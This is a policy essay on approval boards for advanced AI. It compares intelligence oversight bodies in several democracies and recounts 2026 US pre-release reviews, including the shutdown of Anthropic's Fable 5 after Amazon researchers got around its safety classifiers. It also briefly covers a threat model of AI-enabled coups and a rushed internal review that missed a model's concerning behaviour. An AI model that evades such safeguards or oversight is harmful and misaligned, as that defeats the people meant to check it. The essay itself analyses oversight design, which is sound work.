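# Approval boards for advanced AI: who sits on them, how fast they decide and how independent they are

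## What an approval board does

An approval board is a panel whose consent an organisation needs, by law or by agreement, before taking a particular action. Several democracies use such boards to control surveillance and hacking by their intelligence services. Writers on AI governance now propose them for frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). They also propose them for sensitive AI actions, meaning uses of AI that could do grave harm or concentrate power, such as cyber operations, mass surveillance and the use of force.

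An approval board decides whether an applicant may use or release an advanced AI system. The applicant might be an intelligence service that has found a way into a hostile network and wants to send an AI system through it that night, before the owner closes the hole. It might also be a company that wants to release a finished model by morning because a rival is about to release one. The board's members have a file that the applicant wrote, and perhaps a few hours. Can former officials, judges and serving staff decide that fast and still examine what they approve? No board has a long record in AI, so most of the evidence comes from the intelligence boards.

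### One request, start to finish

The Dutch board, the TIB (roughly "review committee for the use of powers"), publishes enough about its work for an outsider to follow a single request. Its annual report for 2025 describes a hacking request from the MIVD, the military intelligence service.

The MIVD took the request to the defence minister, who consented. The board reviewed the minister's decision rather than deciding in the minister's place. Dutch law specifies which powers need both the minister's consent and the board's review. Somebody would have to write an equivalent list for AI. *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI framework* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) suggested that the American government publish the thresholds that trigger its review of frontier models, as export-control rules have long done for encryption.

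The file comes next and contains most of what the members will know about the operation. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) outlines one for government uses of AI: a technical description of the system and its safeguards, the test results, who may operate the system, what they may use it for, and what changes they may make later without asking again.

In the Netherlands, three members read the file. Two have broad experience as judges or elsewhere in the judiciary, and one has technical expertise. Legal and technical advisers support them. The members apply five tests: the service must need the power, the harm must not outweigh the purpose, a milder power must not be enough, the service must aim the power as narrowly as possible, and the request must meet the law's formal requirements.

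A panel like this is quasi-judicial, meaning it sits outside the ordinary courts but applies a legal test to individual cases, often with judges as members. Canada has a one-person version. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a retired superior court judge, working part-time, decides whether a minister's reasons for authorising certain intelligence activities are reasonable.

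The TIB rejected the MIVD's request after weighing the hack's harm against its purpose. The request did not describe the hack's specific technical risks, although the TIB already knew that such risks existed. The TIB ruled that without this description, neither it nor the minister could make an informed judgement. The ruling was binding, so the MIVD could not go ahead. The minister could have appealed to the Council of State under a temporary law that covered this request, but did not.

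The Dutch TIB decides about 96 per cent of requests within a week of the minister's consent, and it can question the service or ask for a presentation. Canada's commissioner has 30 days to decide. Most boards also have an urgent route that lets an action start at once and be reviewed afterwards. In the Netherlands, a minister can consent orally when the service must act within seven days and cannot wait for the ordinary procedure. If the TIB later finds the consent unlawful, the service may have to destroy everything it has collected.

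Approvals usually come with limits. Dutch approvals generally last three months, after which the service has to justify the operation again. The TIB can also add remarks to an approval. In 2024 the Canadian commissioner attached a condition to an authorisation for a foreign dataset because the record of an earlier compliance incident was incomplete, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner.

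Once an operation is approved, a separate Dutch body, the CTIVD, checks whether the service does what it said it would, both while the operation runs and after it ends. The CTIVD and the approving body now want a single supervisor to handle both approval and checking, arguing that people who follow an operation from start to finish are better placed to judge risks and to step in. That argument seems at least as strong for AI, because a board that never hears how its approvals turned out has little chance of learning which files were misleading.

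### Approval, advice, testing and inspection

Prior approval is review in which an action cannot begin until the reviewers approve it. The test is whether the action is blocked if they refuse or do not respond. In Canada, the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner states that the activities under review cannot take place without the commissioner's approval.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, describes a seven-member body inside an AI company that would review sensitive government contracts before signature. A contract could proceed if the body neither objected nor extended the review period within ten business days of receiving complete documents. The body's objections would be advisory. The chief scientist or chief executive could override them, but would have to explain the decision in writing, and an annual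 report to AI staff would count the overrides. The body would have true approval power over only one kind of decision, removing or weakening the company's monitoring of these customers, because every other check depends on that monitoring.

Testing produces evidence about what a model can do or tends to do, but doesn't determine who acts on that evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate" that separates testing from acting on the results. Companies, and later independent testers, would run the evaluations. A regulator could then authorise deployment or require more tests, more safeguards or further training.

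Inspectors look at an action under way, and auditors usually look at one that has finished. Either can find things that nobody predicted in a file, but they may find them too late. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties now hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure to connect them. They write that independent evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop". An approval board combines checking with the authority to stop, for one decision at a time. This achieves little if the applicant can choose which decisions need approval.

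### Release, internal use and single actions

Proposals for AI boards differ in what the board would approve, and the differences affect nearly everything else about the design.

An approval board's most familiar task is deciding whether a company may release a model. The applicant might submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), such decisions are hard because nobody knows much about the downstream effects and companies can release a model in many different ways. A company that offers a model through its own servers can later withdraw access, but it can't do so once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

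A model can also do damage before release, because the company developing it may already be using it to write code and run experiments. A board that decides only on releases would miss this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a board to decide on internal use. A team of employees would evaluate the model, put safeguards in place and write a report. The board, which would be independent of that team, would then decide whether the company may use the model internally and, if so, who gets access and for what purpose.

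The last thing a board might approve is a single sensitive action, such as tonight's cyber operation. Approving the model doesn't settle whether that action should go ahead. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) makes a related point about deployments, and proposes scoring a system's suitability for one particular setting separately from any verdict on the model. O'Keefe's main example shows why the setting matters. He imagines a government system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Even if the model passed every laboratory test, officials could use the system against their political opponents and leave their allies alone, and no release review would catch that. O'Keefe wants Congress to approve each such deployment by statute, which is a slow procedure for a system that would then handle thousands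 of cases.

The workload differs too. A release board might see a few dozen requests a year, each new and large, while the TIB handles almost 100 a week, many of them renewals. A board for single AI actions would have a workload closer to the TIB's, so its members would have far less time for each request than a release board would.

### What counts as rubber-stamping

Critics tend to call a board a rubber stamp when it approves nearly everything. But a high approval rate is also what a good board would show if it received good requests. Rubber-stamping is better understood as approving requests without the scrutiny that would catch the bad ones, so the quantity of interest is the chance that a bad request fails. Call it *d*. If *b* is the share of requests that are bad, and *f* is the chance that the board refuses a sound one, then the refusal rate is

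*r* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Two boards with the same refusal rate can catch very different shares of the bad requests they receive. For example, if two boards each receive 1,000 requests and refuse 10, all of them bad, both have a refusal rate of 1 per cent. But if Board A received only those 10 bad requests and Board B received 500, Board A caught every bad request it received and Board B caught one in fifty.

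Outsiders can usually see only the refusal rate, *r*. They have to guess the share of requests that are faulty, *b*, and the share of those that the board catches, *d*. The board also affects *b*, because applicants who expect a close reading stop sending weak requests. The TIB's refusal rate of 4.5 per cent in 2025 could come from a careful board or a careless one. To measure *d* directly, someone would have to plant requests with known faults among the real ones and count how many the board approved.

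One way to assess a board is to ask whether its members can catch bad requests. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* points out that a person can satisfy a formal requirement for human review while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Even a conscientious board member will approve bad requests if she lacks these things.

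### Why speed, independence and expertise conflict

Insiders, meaning board members who work for the organisation under review or its close partners, or who made their career there, can get information and expertise most easily. An engineer who helped to train a model needs no briefing on it, but she has colleagues who want to release it and perhaps owns shares in the company. An outsider has less to lose by refusing approval, but has to learn the system from documents and interviews while the applicant presses for a quick decision.

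Anthropic tried a fast review by its own staff for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. According to the model's system card, the company held the model back for 24 hours before letting it work as an agent in its internal tools. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block. The review did not catch the most concerning behaviour that Anthropic eventually saw in the model, which appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

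Anthropic gave several reasons why the check failed. Many of the worst behaviours were rare, so testers needed a large number of transcripts to see them. The automated auditor struggled to simulate the very long tasks that worried the company most. Because only a small group had access, the model met a narrower range of situations, and the short window led people to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals beforehand. This is one case, reported by the company itself, but a company has no obvious motive to invent a failure of its own safety check. A day was too short even for reviewers with about as much expertise as anyone could have had.

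*AI Behind Closed Doors* prefers outside experts to employees as board members, because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and may be more willing to open further inquiries. The paper would also let the board consult more experts when in doubt. Each of these inquiries takes time. The paper adds that an outside board's usefulness depends on its authority, and that it matters who can overrule or disband it.

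The Dutch arrangement partly solves this problem. The TIB is a standing body of outsiders who see the same services every week and have come to know their work, which is presumably how they spotted the risks missing from the MIVD's file. The drawback of this familiarity is that a reviewer may start coaching applicants. In 2025 the TIB foresaw that it would have to reject the renewal of an operation that had run for years, because the service had applied under the temporary law. It suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead. The service did so, and the TIB approved the new request at once. The suggestion was probably a bit of both good sense and coaching.

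### How far the comparison with intelligence services goes

Intelligence services are the closest comparison because their boards face most of the same difficulties at once. The files are secret and often technical, and some requests are urgent. Nobody can warn the target of a hack, so the board doesn't hear from the person with the most reason to object. The public can't check the board's work either. Wark, in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, expects that outsiders will never see a Canadian authorisation for a sensitive operation unless somebody leaks one. A board for AI cyber operations would face all of these difficulties. A board that approves model releases would face some of them, since a full account of a model's dangerous abilities is also a guide to using those abilities.

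These boards have also begun to face pressure to keep up with AI. In *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a study of British surveillance law for the prime minister, Anderson (2023) wrote that AI could help the agencies cope with their growing load of data. He said this depended on whether the people who authorise and oversee the work could keep up, using AI themselves if necessary.

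The comparison is much weaker for the question the board has to answer. Most intelligence boards judge whether an intrusion on somebody's rights is lawful. The members usually know roughly what the intrusion will be, and have to decide whether the purpose justifies it. Canada's commissioner looks for reasons that are justified, transparent and intelligible, and must give the minister's judgement some deference. A minister can pass that test by reasoning well, but a company can reason well about a frontier model and still be wrong because its tests missed important behaviour. The TIB did deal with technical risk in the hacking case, but it refused because the file left out known risks, and it did not have to estimate how large they were. An AI board would often have to make that estimate, including for risks that nobody has yet described.

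Mistakes are also harder to undo. A Dutch service can delete data it should not have collected, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public.

Product regulators have more practice with this kind of judgement. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which requires manufacturers to get a permit before they test an unregistered pesticide. Applicants must submit earlier findings on toxicity and environmental harm, and the agency can block the test if the safety data fall short. This is closer to an AI release board's work than anything in the TIB's five tests. But pesticide makers do not need an answer overnight, and toxicologists broadly agree on how to measure toxicity, whereas evaluators of frontier models have no agreed measure for most of the dangers a board would ask about.

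## How advanced AI is reviewed before release or sensitive use

The US government reviews some frontier models before release. President Trump set up the review, which is voluntary for companies, with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Within a month, the government had forced one company to switch off its newest models and persuaded another to let officials vet its first customers.

### Executive Order 14409

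The Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security run the review, according to the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency. The three departments consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Commerce Department. The order does not reserve a place for a judge or an outside expert.

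The agencies first build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", early users that the government helps pick. The public release can come even later. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump abandoned it, Tom's Hardware reported.

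The review is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for any licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a company that takes part can't sue under it if officials treat the company unfairly. The order doesn't specify what happens when the 30 days run out. As written, it doesn't let the reviewers block a release, so they are not an approval board.

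The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would escape review if it was only mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

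### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

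On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos model.

The White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and Bessent met the next day to decide what to do, according to a Politico report that the Hindustan Times retold in *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Officials then tried in three calls to persuade Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to withdraw the model. Amodei argued that Amazon's method was narrow and did not unlock the model's hacking skills in general.

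The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official as saying the government acted only after "begging them for hours". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had previously told it of a national security threat. On either account, about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the order.

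The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

No panel considered the case. Lutnick had called Amodei that day on Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to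 Fable an Export?* describes such a letter as a way to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence.

The quality of the evidence is harder to judge. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, and he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group within the Commerce Department.

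Anthropic then tested other models, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration, according to Axios. If they are right, officials had learned that somebody could trick Fable 5, but not whether the trick gave an attacker anything new. The government had found the original safeguards inadequate, but Anthropic says that the government's own testers, researchers at CAISI, tested them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

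Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision specifies how hard a model must be to trick. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that is impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

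Lawyers also doubted that the order's legal grounds applied to the case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that Commerce had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain.

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of appealing. But Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

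Three days later Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, engineers to work beside government testers and computing power for government research.

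A reviewing body with fixed rules would have had to state the problem and what would fix it. Here the two sides settled both in private, so other developers can learn very little from the case about what their own models must withstand.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the government set milder conditions for OpenAI, which had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 and had shown officials the model's capabilities. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked the company to start with a small group of customers and let the government approve each one. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, put the group at around 20. OpenAI agreed and began the limited preview on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American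 Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Officials had more evidence than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time testing the model and had brought in outside experts. It concluded that the model stayed below the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. During the preview, government agencies could also watch how the model performed in real use. A staged release is a better form of review than a recall because reviewers can learn about the model while few people are exposed to it, and nobody loses a tool they already depend on.

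The standard was still unclear, though. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both saw the company's next model as "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*), but the agencies had not yet finished the framework meant to define a covered model. Companies also did not know which part of the government was in charge, since the White House had approached OpenAI and the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic.

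OpenAI had no decision to appeal because, formally, the government had only made a request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for it to be published. The White House had shown it to selected technology companies but not to most smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework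 is an incumbent advantage*. The government had still not published it by 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. In a separate White House accord, signed in September, companies promise internal and outside checks, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law.

Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, but not for how long each review takes and how it ends. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the government should publish yearly figures on both and give prompt notice when it restricts a model. It adds that, days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

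A White House official denied to CNBC that the government now approves releases and said that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to a Greek summary by Reporter.gr. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the order's voluntary path.

The progressive Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, two think tanks that often disagree, have both concluded that the United States now has licensing in all but name. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) appeared on the day OpenAI began its preview. The think tanks' conclusion seems right for any company that watched what happened to Fable 5. A developer that declines a White House request can't be sure it will still be allowed to sell its model the next evening.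 In effect it needs consent, but it can't find out who will decide or what they will look for.

### Proposals for a standing reviewer

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" on 14 July. He modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, which is funded by the industry and answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template, developed with Bessent's involvement.

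This account of the plan comes from *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Two of the three held senior AI posts in the government, at the NSA and at the national standards institute. Nguyen and colleagues like the basic form but distrust the funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the public lost trust in the ratings. FINRA guards against capture by requiring its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues worry that this protection weakens as the public governors acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

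One proposal would split the work three ways. A group that takes no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would carry out the tests, for example the research organisation RAND working with a civil liberties group. Each company would have to commit money and access to its models for several years in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

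These measures would help produce honest tests, but they would not settle what happens when a model fails one. The body that Nguyen and colleagues propose would issue certificates, but they do not give it the power to block a release. Hassabis's plan, as they describe it, would eventually require companies to take part in the process, which does not necessarily mean they would have to pass.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Pentagon for money rather than on developers. This makes them better placed to resist a company than to resist the government. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed private certifiers that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers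 could choose whether to use them, and those that did would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the model.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Nobody under the order itself; Commerce has used export controls |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under government supervision | Unclear; companies would eventually have to take part |
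| Nguyen and colleagues | Public-interest institutions | Nobody; the body would issue certificates |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres | Nobody; agencies would still decide which models count as covered |
| Ball | Private certifiers | Nobody; uncertified developers would go without legal protection |
| De Mooy | Government reviewers | The government, with written reasons and an appeal |
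| Center for American Progress | Left to Congress | The president, temporarily, subject to the courts |

De Mooy's proposal is the closest to an approval board. The review would have a time limit, after which the company could release its model. To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to cite a legal power and explain why it was using it. Reviewers could choose among a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay to gather more evidence. A company that disagreed could appeal to another government authority.

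Allowing release when the reviewer misses the deadline protects companies from slow reviews, but it also gives applicants a reason to submit unfavorable evidence late. Starting the review period only when the file is complete, as the proposal for AI companies' government contracts does, would remove that reason.

Bills before Congress mostly concern testing and disclosure. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. The main advantage of this threshold is that developers can predict the number of operations before they start training. But De Mooy points out that a company can make a model much more capable after training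 with little extra computing, so she would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and let the president restrict a model for a limited time. Any restriction would require disclosure and could be challenged in court, and Congress might also have the right to overrule it.

### The case against prior approval

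Companies object most often to delay. OpenAI said that government control of access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Delay does harm when attackers already have something nearly as good. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes close to the leading American models on independent benchmarks, and David Sacks, a former White House AI chief, has warned that bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead.

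Yet the delays so far have been shorter than those companies choose for themselves. GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between its preview and the government's clearance. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the company postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei said he might extend the delay in January. A 30-day review would fit within those six weeks.

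Uncertainty about how long a review will take probably does more harm than the wait, because a company can plan around a fixed month. The Fable 5 case also suggests that a late review does more harm than an early one. De Mooy notes that hospitals, banks and universities build their work on these models. They had no warning that one could disappear overnight. If officials had found Amazon's method before 9 June, only Anthropic would have had to wait.

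Political retaliation is a more serious worry. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it shut down Fable 5. The Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was. It imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access to a new model just before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival he had invested in go ahead.

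Written reasons and an appeal would make such abuses easier to expose, but would not prevent all of them, because an official can find a plausible security reason for holding back almost any frontier model. The board's membership therefore matters as well as its procedure. Abolishing review would not remove the danger of abuse. The government used export controls against Anthropic although no law had set up a system for approving models, and it could do so again. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model, but he objected to an "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach".

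Prior approval may also favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and already know the officials. The framework's selective preview and the list of organisations with early access are some evidence for this. De Mooy puts the list at roughly 100 organisations, and the government has published no criteria for it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. That would spare small companies, including any that had built a dangerous model. Reviewing such a model in advance would matter most if the company planned to publish the weights.

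Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. They add that a certificate for one version of a model is of little use once the developer changes it. Because the science of testing is also unsettled, they would certify a company's testing and monitoring instead of individual models, and state openly that the early results are provisional. This is sensible advice for a certifier, but it is less help to a board that has to approve or reject a particular model within days. Such a board would have to decide how much doubt it could accept.

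### Who approves a single use

When the government picks a model's first customers, it moves partway from approving models to approving uses. It decides who may use the system but not for what purpose. For the government's own uses, the rules let agencies decide the purpose, and no outsider has to approve any particular operation. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing the agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to national security staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies must also ensure that these systems are reliable and controllable and operate within the law.

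The supplier can try to fill the gap through its contract. Anthropic tried this while negotiating to provide AI for classified systems, and has been in conflict with the Pentagon since February 2026 over how the military could use its models. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic asked the Pentagon on 17 April to withdraw the label and also challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In June it told the court the case was ready for a decision, as MLex reported in *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026).

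That court can rule on whether the Pentagon was entitled to apply the label, but neither it nor anyone else outside the dispute has the job of deciding whether a given military use of AI is acceptable. Both parties are poor judges of that. Anthropic doesn't know the details of secret operations, and voters didn't choose it to set limits on the armed forces. The Pentagon wants to use the system, so it has an obvious reason to interpret the limits loosely. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes the same problem for the release of models, where the decision falls to either firms with large commercial incentives or officials who may decide in secret.

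A board could decide the question instead of Anthropic or the Pentagon, but Anthropic would have to supply its models for some uses it dislikes, and the Pentagon would have to accept that the board might refuse an operation it wanted.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason to require more than one approver for the most dangerous uses. Leaders trying to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials have sometimes refused. If AI systems can do those people's work, their refusal no longer protects anyone. Requiring several parties to approve a high-stakes use would restore some of that protection.

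A little arithmetic shows how much this could help. Suppose each approver has a chance *d* of catching a bad request, and any one of *k* approvers can block it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

If each of three approvers independently catches 30 per cent of bad requests, together they would catch about 66 per cent. But if each also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound requests, together they would refuse about 14 per cent of those. That many wrongful refusals may be acceptable for a use that could help someone take over a country, but probably not for routine work.

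The gain depends on the approvers' independence. Three people who read the same misleading file will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance of catching the problem stays close to 30 per cent. The same is true of three officials whom one president can dismiss. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a case in which that president may also be the applicant.

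## Boards led by judges

Democracies have put judges on the boards that approve secret surveillance, partly because a president can dismiss an official far more easily than a judge. Six of these boards differ in who sits with the judge, how closely they examine a request and whether the applicant has to accept a refusal.

### Six boards compared

The United States relies on serving judges. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven, all federal trial judges who also keep their ordinary cases, and one judge decides each application. To approve a wiretap on a suspected spy, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the government's rules for limiting what it keeps and shares meet the statute. A senior official certifies that the purpose of the wiretap is to gather foreign intelligence, and even when the target is an American, the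 judge can reject that certificate only if it is clearly wrong. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the intelligence is worth the intrusion. After a refusal, the government can appeal to a panel of three other judges, but it can't take the same application to a more sympathetic judge on the court.

Under Britain's "double lock", a minister or police chief decides to issue a surveillance warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner then approves or refuses it. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). About 15 current and recently retired judges from the country's senior courts were to fill these posts when the system began, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*. Separate staff, not the judges, authorise requests for communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when, according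 to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). If a commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the head of the office, also a senior judge, to decide instead, but cannot appeal any further.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner has a similar role but no fellow commissioners.

France's board is the largest and has the weakest formal powers. The CNCTR, a national commission that reviews intelligence techniques, has nine members: four members of parliament, two judges from each of the country's two highest courts, and one expert in electronic communications. It advises the prime minister on whether a request is lawful and proportionate. One of the judges can give that advice alone on a routine request, so the mixed membership matters mainly for new or difficult questions. The prime minister can overrule the commission, but since 2021 the commission's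 president must then take the case to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The operation must wait for the ruling unless the prime minister invokes an emergency. In ordinary cases, this makes the commission's objection nearly as strong as a refusal.

Sweden's Defence Intelligence Court approves the interception of electronic signals by one agency, the FRA, and nobody can appeal its decisions. A judge sits with two "special members", whom the government appoints for their relevant expertise. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the Swedish court can approve a mission only if no less intrusive method would serve the purpose and the expected intelligence clearly outweighs the possible harm to privacy.

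The court has begun to reserve its full panel for harder decisions. *Lag om ändring i lagen (2009:966) om Försvarsunderrättelsedomstol* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), an amending law in force since August, lets the presiding judge decide alone on simple additions to a mission the court has already approved. These include access to another cable, or new search terms that don't point directly to a particular person. The law also raised the maximum number of special members from six to eight. A later amendment in Svensk författningssamling will rename the court the Intelligence Court in January 2027.

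The Dutch TIB comes closest to guaranteeing that someone with technical training votes on every request. It also has three substitute members, drawn from the same two backgrounds as the permanent ones.

| Board | Who decides | Test | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | One serving judge | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent; adequate limits on keeping and sharing data | Binding; the government can appeal |
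| British Judicial Commissioners | One serving or retired senior judge, after a minister or police chief | Whether the conclusions on necessity and proportionality survive judicial review principles | Binding, unless the head of the office approves the warrant instead |
| Dutch TIB | Two members with judicial experience and one technical expert | Necessity, proportionality, milder means, targeting and formal completeness | Binding; the minister can appeal only under a temporary law |
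| French CNCTR | Four judges, four members of parliament and one technical expert; one judge for routine requests | Whether the request is lawful and proportionate | Advisory; a court rules if the prime minister disagrees |
| Canadian Intelligence Commissioner | One retired judge | Whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable | Binding |
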